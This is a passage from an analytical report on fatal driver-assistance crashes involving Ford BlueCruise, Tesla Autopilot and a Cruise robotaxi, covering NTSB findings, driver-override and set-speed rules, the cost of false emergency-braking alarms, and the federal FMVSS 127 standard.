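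Glances this short are of little use for spotting a rare hazard. The NTSB cites an experiment in which people viewed brief clips of road scenes and missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards when only 1% of clips contained one. The driver later told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

For its top ratings, Euro NCAP instead requires systems to add up the time a driver spends looking away and detect distraction once the total reaches 10 seconds within any 30-second period. The count restarts only after the driver looks at the road for two seconds. It is uncertain whether this would have helped in San Antonio. The driver received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each after at least five seconds of looking away, so the total could have reached 10 seconds by the second alert. But no record shows whether he looked at the road for two seconds between the alerts or just after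 the second one. He also went back to the screen after both alerts.

The NTSB's total of 14 to 20 seconds spent looking away in the last 30 seconds is probably too high. It includes the glance that led to the alert at 29 seconds, and most of that glance came before the 30 seconds began. The time spent looking away within those 30 seconds was at least 10 seconds.

In Philadelphia, the monitoring failed for a different reason. The system recorded the driver as looking at the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before impact. An image from two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. NTSB investigators recreated her position with a volunteer driver in a parked Mach-E. When he looked at a phone held there, upright or sideways, the system classified his gaze as directed at the windscreen. A stricter timer would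 not have caught this because the system had not recorded her looking away.

### Causes, recommendations and Ford's response

The NTSB attributed both crashes primarily to the drivers. In San Antonio, the probable cause was that the driver relied too heavily on the automation, became distracted, probably by the navigation display, and failed to respond. The contributing factors were the Honda's position in the road and the system's inability to detect and respond to the car. In Philadelphia, the probable cause was the driver's impairment by alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and her distraction, probably by her phone. The contributing factors were her speed and Ford's failure to integrate its speed-management feature properly with BlueCruise. The NTSB did not mention the 65 mph rule in either statement of cause.

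Ford drew a more favourable conclusion. Its spokesperson said the investigation had "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that alcohol was "a key factor in these incidents", according to Noble, in *Safety board recommends changes to Ford BlueCruise after fatal crashes* (2026). Alcohol was a key factor in Philadelphia. In San Antonio, police found no sign that the Mach-E's driver was intoxicated, though the man he hit had been drinking. Noble also reported Ford's position that the functioning of AEB and Intelligent ACC was not found to be a factor in either crash. That is hard to reconcile with the NTSB's contributing factors, unless "functioning" means only that both systems worked as designed.

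The NTSB recommended that Ford revise its driver monitoring to add up short distractions, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it, and alert drivers sooner. Its second recommendation was that Ford require AEB to be on whenever BlueCruise is in use and set tighter limits on speeding. Ford said it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration". It had already met part of the second, because BlueCruise versions from 1.4 onwards work only with AEB on. The crashed cars had version 1.0, but both had AEB on, so that change would not have made a difference. Shepardson reported for Reuters that the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, found that both crashes would still have happened with the updated BlueCruise.

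The NTSB's other recommendations went to the government. It asked NHTSA to set requirements for driver monitoring, data recording and systems that notify manufacturers of crashes. It also asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines that include maximum speeds based on what the whole system can do, which is the request closest to the 65 mph rule. Limiting hands-free driving to 65 mph would close the gap without changing how ACC treats stationary objects. But it would also stop people from using the feature at the speed limit on roads like Interstate 10, which Ford might well resist.

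For now, US manufacturers largely decide such matters themselves. Drivers could switch off automatic emergency braking (AEB) while using BlueCruise, which the NTSB (2026) blamed on the lack of federal performance standards. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes* (2026), Homendy complained that American carmakers "are left to create and test to their own standards".

NHTSA has pursued the rule more directly. It opened a preliminary investigation in April 2024 and upgraded it in January 2025 to an engineering analysis covering about 129,000 Mach-Es. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025), sent that June, ordered Ford to hand over internal documents on any design choice that restricts braking according to the car's speed or the type of hazard. It also asked for the engineering justification for each speed threshold, the alternatives Ford had considered and any changes since. Shepardson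 reported that NHTSA still had three BlueCruise investigations pending on 31 March 2026, the day the NTSB presented its findings. Ford's answers should show whether it chose 65 mph from test data on false alarms or by judgement.

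## Rules that keep a car moving: set speed, driver override and pulling over

Ford's 65 mph rule stopped cruise control from slowing for one kind of obstacle. Other action rules keep a car moving, or set it moving again, unless perception detects a reason to stop. These rules work well when the road is clear. But if perception misses an obstacle, they apply just as they would on an empty road, so the car keeps going and may even accelerate.

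### Returning to the set speed

According to the NTSB, Tesla's adaptive cruise control brakes at up to 0.5 g (about 4.9 m/s²) behind a slower vehicle and accelerates back to the set speed once the road ahead is clear. In practice, the road counts as clear when the sensors have not identified anything the system is designed to slow for.

The crash in Mountain View, California, shows what this rule can do when perception misses an obstacle. On the morning of 23 March 2018, Walter Huang was driving a Tesla Model X south on Highway 101 with Autopilot on and the cruise control set to 75 mph, 10 mph above the limit. Where an exit lane split off to the left, the car steered into the wedge of paved road between the two routes. The NTSB's preliminary report on the crash, from June 2018, gives the last eight seconds:

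| Seconds before impact | What the car did |
|---|---|
| 8 | Followed another vehicle at about 65 mph |
| 7 | Began to steer left, still following that vehicle |
| 4 | Was no longer following a vehicle |
| 3 to 0 | Accelerated from 62 to 70.8 mph, without braking or steering away |

In the last three seconds the car gained about 9 mph, which raised its energy at impact by about 30%. It covered roughly 89 metres in that time. If it had instead braked at 3 m/s² over the same distance, it would have hit the barrier at about 34 mph. (These are calculations from the recorded speeds, not NTSB figures.)

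However, the car could not have braked for the barrier without recognising it. The barrier was a crash attenuator, a metal structure that crumples to protect cars from the end of a concrete wall. An earlier crash had flattened it, and The Almanac, a local newspaper, reported that Huang would probably have survived if a working one had been in place. In its 2020 final report, the NTSB found that Tesla's collision-avoidance systems were not designed to detect attenuators and did not detect this one. As a result, Autopilot accelerated towards the set speed, FCW gave no alert and AEB did not activate.

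A more cautious rule could have reduced the damage even without better perception. If the car had held its speed for a few seconds after it stopped following the other vehicle, it would have hit the barrier at 62 mph. A stricter rule would let the car accelerate only after the software had positively identified clear road ahead. Either rule would make the car slower to speed up in ordinary traffic, where vehicles ahead often change lanes and the road beyond them is usually open. Drivers might find that annoying and press the accelerator themselves, which would create other problems.

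The NTSB described the acceleration in a formal finding but did not name the return to the set speed as a cause or contributing factor. It said the probable cause was that Autopilot steered the car into the wedge because of the system's limitations, and that Huang did not respond. He was probably distracted by a game on his phone and relied too much on the automation. Tesla's ineffective monitoring of his attention contributed to the crash, and the damaged attenuator made his injuries worse.

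### Emergency braking and crossing traffic

In Williston, Florida, in 2016, the driver of a Tesla Model S set the cruise control to 74 mph in a 65 mph zone. This was his last recorded input, 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash. The cruise control detected no vehicle ahead for the final 1 minute 35 seconds, so the car held its set speed. An oncoming lorry then turned left across the road, and the car went under its trailer at 74 mph.

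The NTSB calculated that the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to notice each other. Braking at 0.5 g, the most the cruise control could apply, the car would have needed about 112 metres to stop from 74 mph, a distance it would cover in 3.4 seconds at that speed. So fairly ordinary braking may have been enough to stop in time, depending on how early the lorry's turn became apparent. The data show no sign that the software detected it.

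Tesla designed its emergency braking for slow, stopped or decelerating vehicles ahead in the same lane. The cruise control also had a fallback for obstacles that the camera detected but could not classify as vehicles, which worked only if the radar detected them too. This was a sensible precaution against classification errors, and in principle it could have covered the side of a trailer, but in this crash the system did not detect the trailer.

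Tesla was not unusual in this. NHTSA surveyed a dozen manufacturers and several suppliers, and none said that its emergency braking up to the 2016 model year was designed for crossing traffic. In NHTSA's track tests, neither a Tesla nor a Mercedes responded effectively to a crossing vehicle, though the Tesla avoided most rear-end crashes.

Engineers could have dealt with the gap by limiting where Autopilot worked. The software already distinguished between kinds of road, but used this mainly to cap the cruising speed. On a divided highway like the one near Williston, the cap was 90 mph. On an undivided road the driver had used earlier, it was 5 mph over the speed limit, and where the software could not determine a limit, it was 45 mph. No rule kept Autopilot off roads with junctions, even though Tesla told drivers in the owner's manual to use the steering function only on "highways and limited-access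 roads".

The NTSB recommended such a restriction in 2017. By then Tesla had shortened the time drivers could keep their hands off the wheel before a warning and made the timing depend partly on the type of road. Drivers could still turn Autopilot on wherever the lane markings were good enough.

On 1 March 2019 a Tesla Model 3 hit the side of a lorry's trailer in Delray Beach, Florida. The crash closely resembled the one in Williston, according to the NTSB's *Partial Automation Investigations*. The lorry was crossing the highway from a driveway. The car was travelling at about 68 mph in a 55 mph zone, and the driver had turned on Autopilot only about 10 seconds earlier. The system detected no hands on the wheel for almost 8 seconds before the impact. It neither warned him nor braked, and the NTSB found that its collision warning and emergency braking were not designed for crossing traffic.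 Earlier and more frequent hands-off warnings would have done little, because the car crashed before any reasonable timer would have run out.

The NTSB gave nearly the same probable cause for both crashes. The lorry driver failed to give way, and the Tesla driver was inattentive because he relied too much on the automation. The NTSB did not list the set-speed rule as a cause or a contributing factor in either crash. In Williston, the contributing factor was a design that let the driver disengage from driving for long periods and use Autopilot in ways the manual warned against. In Delray Beach, the NTSB also named Tesla's failure to restrict the system to suitable conditions, and NHTSA's failure to check that manufacturers had done so. It therefore criticised the rules about when the automation could run more than what cruise control did once it was running.

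After the Mountain View crash, the NTSB asked for wider testing of forward collision avoidance in the government's car-rating programme, including tests with roadside safety hardware and crossing vehicles. NHTSA (2020) replied that June. The wider tests would have given manufacturers a reason to make their systems respond to the obstacles involved in these three crashes.

### Why the accelerator outranks the automation

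A driver using cruise control can usually press the accelerator to go faster. In the Teslas discussed here, pressing it also stops the cruise control from braking. When the driver releases the pedal, the cruise control takes over again at the set speed. This is called driver override, and ordinary cruise control has long worked in much the same way.

There is a strong argument for letting the driver override automatic braking with the accelerator. If a car mistakes a bridge for a stopped vehicle and brakes with a lorry close behind, pressing the accelerator is the quickest way for the driver to cancel the mistake. A driver may also need to accelerate off a railway crossing or out of the path of another car. In partial automation the driver is responsible for the car throughout, and it would be hard to defend holding drivers responsible for a car they could not overrule.

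The rule treats pressure on the accelerator as evidence that the driver is watching the road and has decided to go faster. But a driver can also press the pedal by mistake, panic and keep pressing, faint, or leave a foot on it while looking at something else. The pedal sensor's readings are much the same in each case. Uber's rules in Tempe similarly relied on the operator paying attention.

### Katy: a pedal pressed to the floor

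At about 8:03 p.m. on 19 June 2026, a 2025 Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing Martha Avila, 76, who was inside. The driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's more capable partial-automation system. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was travelling at over 70 mph in a 30 mph zone. The street ended at a junction where through traffic had to turn right, and the car went straight on.

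Tesla had already given a similar account. Its head of artificial intelligence, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote that the car reached 73 mph and that the pedal was still pressed after the crash (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The driver had told police that the self-driving software was on, according to *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026). He had engaged it, but by the time of the crash his foot controlled the speed.

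Why he pressed the pedal is unresolved. He told police he had passed out, and his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough", according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*. The searches suggest he was impatient with the software, but they don't show what he was doing that evening. A pedal held down after the crash is consistent with either an unconscious driver or one who believed he was pressing the brake. On 1 July prosecutors charged him with manslaughter, Covering Katy reported.

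The NTSB established in its preliminary report that the driver overrode the system, but it left the probable cause undetermined. It had therefore not decided whether the override rule caused or contributed to the crash. It also did not report when he first pressed the pedal, whether the car detected the house, or whether AEB tried to intervene. The Next Web's summary incorrectly said the NTSB had found that the driver, not the software, caused the crash. NHTSA opened its own special investigation, which by Condon's count was one of 46 into Tesla's driver-assistance technology in a decade.

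A different rule might have helped. If the car accelerated from 30 to 73 mph at a steady 5 m/s², an assumed figure that is plausible for a fast electric car, it would have taken a little under 4 seconds and covered about 88 metres. Software that knew the speed limit and the shape of the junction would have had time to treat a fully pressed pedal as a probable mistake and cut the motor's power. It is perhaps harder to decide what the software should do when a driver floors the accelerator on the same street to escape a car that is about to hit them.

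### Key Largo: a light press and a dropped phone

The crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019 is better documented because it led to a trial. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot along Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road that ended at a T-junction. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through the junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing near it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring Dillon Angulo.

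The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts both sides agreed on before trial. Autopilot limited the cruising speed to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee had raised it to 62 mph by pressing the accelerator, never beyond 20% of the pedal's range. About 66 seconds before the crash, the dashboard displayed a message that cruise control would not brake. The car kept steering, as Tesla had designed it to.

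Perception worked much better here than in Williston. The car detected the stop sign, the line at the junction, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Tahoe. But it gave no audible warning and AEB did not activate, although both FCW and AEB could operate at up to 90 mph. The car had the information it needed to slow down, but something after the perception stage kept it from doing so.

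The two sides agreed that pressing the accelerator had lifted the 45 mph restriction, but disputed whether it had also disabled Autopilot's speed control and automatic emergency braking (AEB). Alan Moore, an expert for the plaintiffs, acknowledged that he had never firmly concluded that AEB should have activated. The Tahoe was parked beyond the junction and out of the car's lane, so AEB might not have braked for it even with McGee's foot off the pedal. These doubts matter because the case is often described as one in which the driver switched off the car's protection.

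Autopilot itself shut down about 1.65 seconds before the collision, with no recorded reason. It gave a visual alert, which could not help McGee, who was looking at the floor. (The same order also states that McGee received no alerts after the cruise-control message, which seems to contradict this.) At 62 mph, the car was then about 46 metres from the Tahoe and needed about 45 metres to stop, under the NTSB's assumptions for emergency braking. So even at that point, full braking might just have prevented the crash if the car had been on dry pavement all the way.

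McGee accepted that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving and that watching the road was his job, but he also testified that he thought the car would stop for a parked car. The override could easily reinforce that misunderstanding because it turned off the system's braking but left its steering on, and a driver whose car is still following the lane feels that the system is still in control.

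The NTSB's list of partial-automation investigations does not include Key Largo, so there is no official finding on whether the override rule caused or contributed to the crash. In August 2025 a jury held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School. It awarded $243 million against Tesla, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million, Fortune (2025) reported. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom declined to overturn the verdict, ruling that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, Electrek reported, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the case as pending after filing a brief that July.

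That brief, *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), supports Tesla on behalf of several business groups. It argues that ordinary buyers would not expect a car they were steering and accelerating themselves to take control back. It also says McGee overrode every safety feature, which treats the disputed point about AEB as settled.

According to the brief, the plaintiffs said the car should have had a block on using Autopilot on that road, a camera to check the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. None of these would have taken away the driver's ability to accelerate, and the plaintiffs' experts accepted that disabling Autopilot there would not have stopped McGee from speeding up. The verdict is therefore weak evidence that driver override is a bad rule. More likely, jurors thought a manufacturer who keeps the rule should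 do more to make sure the driver is paying attention.

### Could the car tell a decision from a mistake?

One option is to let the accelerator pedal override cruise control but not automatic emergency braking (AEB). Cruise control is a convenience, and a driver who presses the pedal just wants to go faster than the set speed. AEB acts only when a crash appears imminent, which an attentive driver would rarely want to ignore. But under this rule, the driver would have no quick way to cancel an emergency stop for something that wasn't there.

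Engineers could instead let AEB override a light press of the accelerator but not a hard one, assuming a hard press is deliberate. That might have helped in Key Largo, where the pedal never went beyond 20%, if AEB had classified the Tahoe as a threat. In Katy, the driver pressed the pedal to the floor, which would have overridden AEB. A rule that treated a fully pressed pedal as a likely error might have helped in Katy but not in Key Largo, so no single pedal threshold covers both crashes.

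Checking the driver's eyes would be more useful. If a camera shows that the driver has been looking at the floor for two seconds, even hard pressure on the accelerator is poor evidence of a decision. The San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes showed that such cameras, and the rules that interpret them, can also be wrong. Still, in Key Largo even an audible warning that the car would not brake for the junction would have been better than a message on a screen that nobody was looking at.

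### A non-fatal comparison: the Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco

Unlike the rules so far, which kept a car moving before a collision, a rule in a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, made the car move again after one. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi braked, but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

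Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to review the crash and published Exponent's findings in January 2024. By the time of the impact, the software had lost accurate track of the woman's position, so it misclassified the collision as a side impact. The action rule for a minor side impact was to pull over out of traffic. A camera on the car's side captured her legs, but the software did not track them as part of a person. It had still not detected her when the car finally stopped. The car stopped because one wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a fault.

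A rule for pulling over made sense. In a statement attached to the NTSB's Williston report, board member Christopher Hart criticised systems that stop the car in its lane when the driver doesn't respond, because a stationary car on a fast road can lead to further collisions. He called the problem the lack of a "graceful exit". A sensible human driver would also move to the kerb after a scrape with another car.

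A human driver would get out or look around before moving if there was any chance of a person under the car. Suppose, using an invented ratio, that pulling over with someone underneath would do 1,000 times as much harm, on average, as staying in the lane. The car should then move only if the chance of someone being there is below 1 in 1,000. Software that acts only on the label "side impact" never makes that comparison. Even a classifier that is right 99% of the time would not be reliable enough if the car has no other way of checking that the space underneath is clear.

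In this case Cruise, not the NTSB, officially identified the rule as a defect. In its November 2023 recall filing, which covered 950 vehicles, Cruise stated that the collision-detection software could make a car pull over after a crash when it should stay where it was, and that this had happened on 2 October. Cruise estimated that a similar event with a risk of serious injury would occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, road testing alone would have been very unlikely to reveal the problem. Cruise changed the software and said that, with the update, the car would have remained stationary.

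## Why engineers suppress braking: the cost of false alarms

Rules for pulling over and rules for braking can both do harm when perception is wrong. Uber delayed braking for a second, and Ford required the highest confidence grade before an emergency stop, both to avoid braking for nonexistent hazards. The engineers had a serious argument for these rules, though the rules look reckless in hindsight.

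An unnecessary sudden stop on a fast road endangers people in the vehicles behind. It also erodes the driver's trust, and someone whose car has twice braked hard for a shadow may well switch the function off. Even Consumer Reports and other supporters of compulsory emergency braking argued that cars must keep false activations to a minimum for safety and public acceptance, according to NHTSA's May 2024 rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*. Emergencies are also very rare, so the system has far more opportunities to brake wrongly than to prevent a crash.

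### How sure should the car be?

Let *p* be the probability that a hazard is real. If the car brakes and nothing is there, the needless stop has a cost, C<sub>false</sub>. If the car does not brake and the hazard is real, the collision has a cost, C<sub>miss</sub>. On average, braking costs (1 − p) × C<sub>false</sub> and not braking costs p × C<sub>miss</sub>. Braking is the better choice when the second figure is larger, which works out as:

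p > C<sub>false</sub> / (C<sub>false</sub> + C<sub>miss</sub>)

If a needless stop is as bad as a missed collision, the car should brake when the hazard is more likely real than not. If a missed collision is 1,000 times as bad, the car should brake when the probability that the hazard is real exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

A ratio of 1,000 is plausible. Suppose one needless stop in 200 leads to a rear-end collision, and such a collision is on average a fifth as harmful as the crash that braking is meant to prevent. The average needless stop then does a thousandth as much harm as a miss. These numbers are invented, and the real ones depend on the traffic. With a lorry close behind, the chance of a rear-end collision might be one in ten, which would raise the threshold for braking to about 2%.

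The formula assumes that braking prevents all the harm. If the car detects the hazard so late that braking prevents only a tenth of the harm, the threshold rises from 0.1% to about 1%. That is still low, so late detection is a weak reason not to brake.

Engineers cannot apply the formula without an actual probability, which perception software often does not provide. They can convert a confidence grade from 0 to 5, like Ford's, into a probability only after someone has measured how often detections at each grade are real.

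### Why most alarms can be false

If a car meets one real emergency every 100,000 km and has only one false alarm every 1,000 km, it will have 100 false alarms for each real emergency. Even if it never misses an emergency, about 99% of its alarms will be false.

An owner who drives 15,000 km a year would get 15 needless emergency stops a year and one useful stop in nearly seven years. Few people would put up with that. Yet each trigger has a 1% chance of being real, ten times the 0.1% threshold, so by the formula the car should brake every time.

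The next table adds a stricter version of the same system, which has a hundredth of the false alarms but misses one real emergency in five. The table measures harm in needless stops and counts a missed collision as 1,000 of them.

| Per 100,000 km | Needless stops | Emergencies missed | Share of triggers that are false | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No emergency braking | 0 | 1 | – | 1,000 |
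| Lax system | 100 | 0 | 99% | 100 |
| Strict system | 1 | 0.2 | 56% | 201 |

The strict system would feel far better to drive, but its total cost is twice that of the lax system. However, drivers who don't trust the lax system might switch it off. If about one in nine owners did so, the two systems would have equal total costs, and if more did, the strict system's would be lower. This is the best argument for suppressing false alarms, and it depends on how drivers behave rather than on the danger of unnecessary stops.

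### The evidence on phantom braking

The evidence is much better on the crashes that emergency braking prevents than on those it may cause. In its 2024 rule, NHTSA called false activations a potential cause of rear-end crashes and warned that it might treat excessive ones as a safety defect. According to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the agency was still asking the public in November 2026 for data on false braking and the risks of unexpected braking, so it seems to lack good figures itself. The NTSB did not report how many of the rear-end collisions in Uber's testing followed a needless stop.

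False alarms are hard to count because cars are not required to record them. While drafting the rule, NHTSA considered requiring cars to store data whenever AEB cut the speed by more than 20 km/h (12 mph). The parts supplier Bosch objected that a recorder cannot determine whether the system's decision was reasonable. Volkswagen said that judging this would usually require camera footage, which most current cars cannot store. NHTSA dropped the idea, but expects that in an investigation it could demand any data manufacturers already collect.

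However, IIHS estimates that AEB halves the rate at which cars run into the vehicle ahead, and that the pedestrian version cuts pedestrian crashes by 25% to 27%. In 2019, crashes in which a car or light truck ran into the vehicle ahead killed 1,798 people in the United States and injured about 574,000. NHTSA expects its rule, which will cost about $354 million a year, to save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries annually. Extra false alarms would have to cause about that much harm to cancel the benefit.

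However, the IIHS estimates come from cars whose makers had already chosen cautious thresholds. They are strong evidence for emergency braking as manufacturers have built it, but they do not show that laxer thresholds would do better.

The evidence that partial automation improves safety is weaker. The NTSB cites an IIHS study of Nissan and BMW cars, which found that adding partial automation to cars with crash-avoidance features did not lower crash rates further. In the two Fords, the crash-avoidance function, which has the better safety record, also had the stricter condition for acting.

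### What waiting buys

A short wait before braking gives the software more evidence. In the lax car above, about 1 alarm in 100 is real. Suppose a real hazard appears again in 90% of fresh sensor readings and a false one in 10%. Each repeat detection multiplies by nine the odds that the hazard is real. The probability rises from 1% to 8% after one repeat, 45% after two and 88% after three. At ten readings a second, three repeats take 0.3 seconds, in which a car at 20 metres per second (45 mph) covers 6 metres.

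The calculation fails if the readings share the same error. A bridge that resembles a stopped car in one radar reading will probably resemble one in the next. If the false hazard reappears as reliably as a real one, the probability stays at 1% however long the car waits, and the car travels another 20 metres every second.

A full second of delay is therefore hard to justify. The software needs only a few readings if their errors are independent, while ten readings add almost no information if the errors are shared. Real errors fall in between, partly because an object looks different as the car gets closer. Honda gave NHTSA the example of a road that curves to the left, where a car parked on the right can appear to be straight ahead. NHTSA replied that software can work out the shape of the road and that it keeps receiving data as the car approaches. This is true, but the data are most reliable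 when the car has the least room left to stop.

A different kind of sensor can help sooner, because it is less likely to make the same errors. According to the NTSB, manufacturers may delay or withhold emergency braking for a stationary vehicle that only the radar has detected. Braking only once the camera also detects an obstacle prevents many false alarms from bridges and signs, but the car then also fails to brake for real hazards that one of the sensors misses, as happened in Williston.

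### Between doing nothing and stopping hard

The formula treats braking as all or nothing, but a car has milder options. A false warning does little harm, so the car can warn at a much lower probability. If a mistaken warning does a hundredth as much harm as a mistaken stop, and warnings prevent a third as much harm as full braking, the threshold for a warning is about 0.003%, a thirtieth of the threshold for full braking. A warning also prompts the driver to look, and drivers make different errors from radar. If the driver does not respond, the warning achieves nothing, so the car needs a stronger action to follow it.

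Light braking is the next step. The table below shows a car at 45 mph that detects a stationary obstacle 30 metres ahead. For hard braking, it uses the NTSB's assumptions of 1 g after a 0.2-second delay.

| Response | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| Brakes hard at once | Stops with about 5 m to spare |
| Waits 0.3 seconds, then brakes hard | about 8 mph |
| Brakes lightly (2 m/s²) for one second, then hard | about 30 mph |
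| Waits one second, then brakes hard | about 38 mph |
| Does not brake | 45 mph |

Light braking while the software checks the hazard takes about 8 mph off the impact speed. If the alarm proves false, the car has lost less than 5 mph and the driver behind has seen brake lights for a second. NHTSA considers extra deceleration below 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) unlikely to cause a crash, and this braking would stay below that threshold. Consumer Reports disagreed, because passengers notice braking of 0.25 g and it could confuse or distract the driver. Even so, a brief distraction is minor compared with the risk that false alarms are supposed to pose.

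The case for full braking is strongest once the car can no longer avoid the collision. The object is close by then, so the sensors usually have their best view of it. Carmakers had worried that early braking might interfere with a driver about to steer around the obstacle, but at this stage steering will not prevent the crash either. Uber's rules in Tempe prohibited hard braking in this situation.

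### A standard that tests both mistakes

The 2024 rule created Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, which covers new cars and light trucks up to 10,000 pounds. *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), requires these vehicles to warn the driver and brake automatically when a collision with a vehicle ahead is imminent. The requirement applies at speeds between 6.2 and 90.1 mph. For pedestrians, the upper limit is 45.3 mph.

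The car must also pass track tests without touching the target:

| Vehicle ahead | Test car's speed | Does the driver brake? |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 6 to 50 mph | No |
| Stopped | 43 to 62 mph | Yes, about a second after the warning |
| Moving at 12 mph | 25 to 50 mph | No |
| Moving at 12 mph | 43 to 62 mph | Yes, about a second after the warning |
| Braking at 0.3 to 0.5 g | 31 or 50 mph | Tested both ways |

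Two further tests check that the car does not brake when it shouldn't. In one, it drives at 50 mph towards a steel plate like those used to cover holes in roadworks. In the other, it passes between two cars stopped in the lanes on either side. In both tests, automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g of deceleration.

These tests cover very little of the problem. An industry group told NHTSA that manufacturers could program a car to pass them, and that current sensors are no longer prone to the errors the tests target. NHTSA agreed that the tests are "by no means comprehensive" but kept them as a minimum. The standard bars overhead structures from the test track, so the tests don't include the overhead signs and bridges that Ford gave as its reason for ignoring stationary vehicles. A few runs also can't measure how often a rare error occurs. To show with 95% confidence that a car has fewer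 than one false alarm per 100,000 km, testers would have to drive it about 300,000 km without one.

### What the standard would mean for the Ford crashes

The NTSB concluded that FMVSS 127 addresses the circumstances of the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes, in which a car at highway speed hit a stationary vehicle at night. The text of the standard only partly supports this. According to the NTSB, the requirement to avoid a collision applies at up to 62 mph and in darkness. But in the eCFR text, the requirement above 50 mph assumes that the driver also brakes, and neither Ford driver braked. The tests with a vehicle ahead are also run in daylight. The broader requirement to brake when a collision is imminent does apply in darkness, and NHTSA requires cars to avoid the pedestrian dummy in the dark.

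Above 62 mph, the standard requires a car to brake before it hits a vehicle ahead but does not set how much speed it must lose. In an NTSB example using the same braking assumptions, a car at 62 mph needs 146 feet (about 45 metres) to stop. A car at 74 mph, the speed in San Antonio, that starts braking 146 feet from a stopped vehicle hits it at about 39 mph. (The formula used earlier for the Philadelphia crash gives about 42 mph.) That would turn a probably fatal or severe crash into one most people would survive without serious injury.

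The example shows only what a car built to pass the 62 mph test might do at a higher speed. NHTSA declined to define "imminent" in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), its November reply to carmakers' petitions. A car that braked at 74 mph only in the last fraction of a second could therefore arguably comply while losing almost no speed. The NTSB called the benefit at such speeds speculative.

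### Does "no contact" force cars to brake too early?

Carmakers objected most strongly to the requirement to avoid all contact. Honda told NHTSA that at the higher test speeds its systems would have to brake when recognition was much less reliable. Bosch said that above about 75 km/h (47 mph) it had trouble consistently combining data from several sensors in time to stop. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group for carmakers, asked that contact with the vehicle ahead be allowed at up to 10 km/h (6 mph). European rules already allow some low-speed contact.

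The allowance would have given the software almost no extra time. A car braking at 1 g needs about 0.4 metres to lose its last 10 km/h, and a car travelling at 50 mph covers that distance in less than 0.02 seconds. Variation between test runs is a better argument for the carmakers. The Alliance pointed out that in NHTSA's low-speed tests of three vehicles, the moment of braking varied by at least 0.15 seconds. If the same variation occurred at 50 mph, a car that normally stopped just short of the target would sometimes hit it at about 18 mph. To be sure of passing every run, manufacturers would have to make the brakes act earlier, which would cause more false alarms with the same perception software.

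For pedestrians, the Alliance proposed allowing impacts of up to 25 km/h (about 15 mph) in the faster tests, and said this would keep the risk of serious injury well below 10%. That was optimistic, since the IIHS summary cited in connection with Tempe puts the risk at 9% for a car of median height at 15 mph. NHTSA rejected the proposal because it considered hitting a person unacceptable at any speed.

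The agency also rejected the claim that cars could not meet the standard. One of the six 2023 models it tested avoided the vehicle ahead at least once in every required condition, though in the hardest condition it did so in only two of five runs. That car cost less than the market average, according to NHTSA. In IIHS tests at 43.5 mph, the share of models that avoided a stopped vehicle in every run rose from 10% to 56% between the 2023 and 2024 model years. Pedestrian braking needed more improvement. Of the 2023 systems IIHS had rated, 17% avoided the pedestrian dummy in every daytime test and 11% did so in every night test.

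The rise from 10% to 56% reflects fewer missed hazards but does not measure false alarms. Carmakers could have achieved it with better perception, which reduces both mistakes, or by making the cars quicker to brake, which reduces missed hazards but causes more false alarms. To tell which, IIHS would have needed to count false alarms in the same cars.

The standard also limits what drivers can do about false alarms. It forbids a switch solely for turning off AEB, except in police vehicles. If another setting, such as a towing mode, disables AEB, it must normally come back on at the next start. The lax system in the earlier example would keep its advantage under this rule because owners could not disable it, but they would have to put up with the needless stops. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the Alliance's president said the standard would "endlessly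 – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers".

### The lawsuit and the proposed delay

On 17 January 2025 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation asked the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the standard. The next month the new administration asked the court to pause the case while it reconsidered the standard. The court agreed, and the case was still on hold in April 2026, according to Harris and colleagues.

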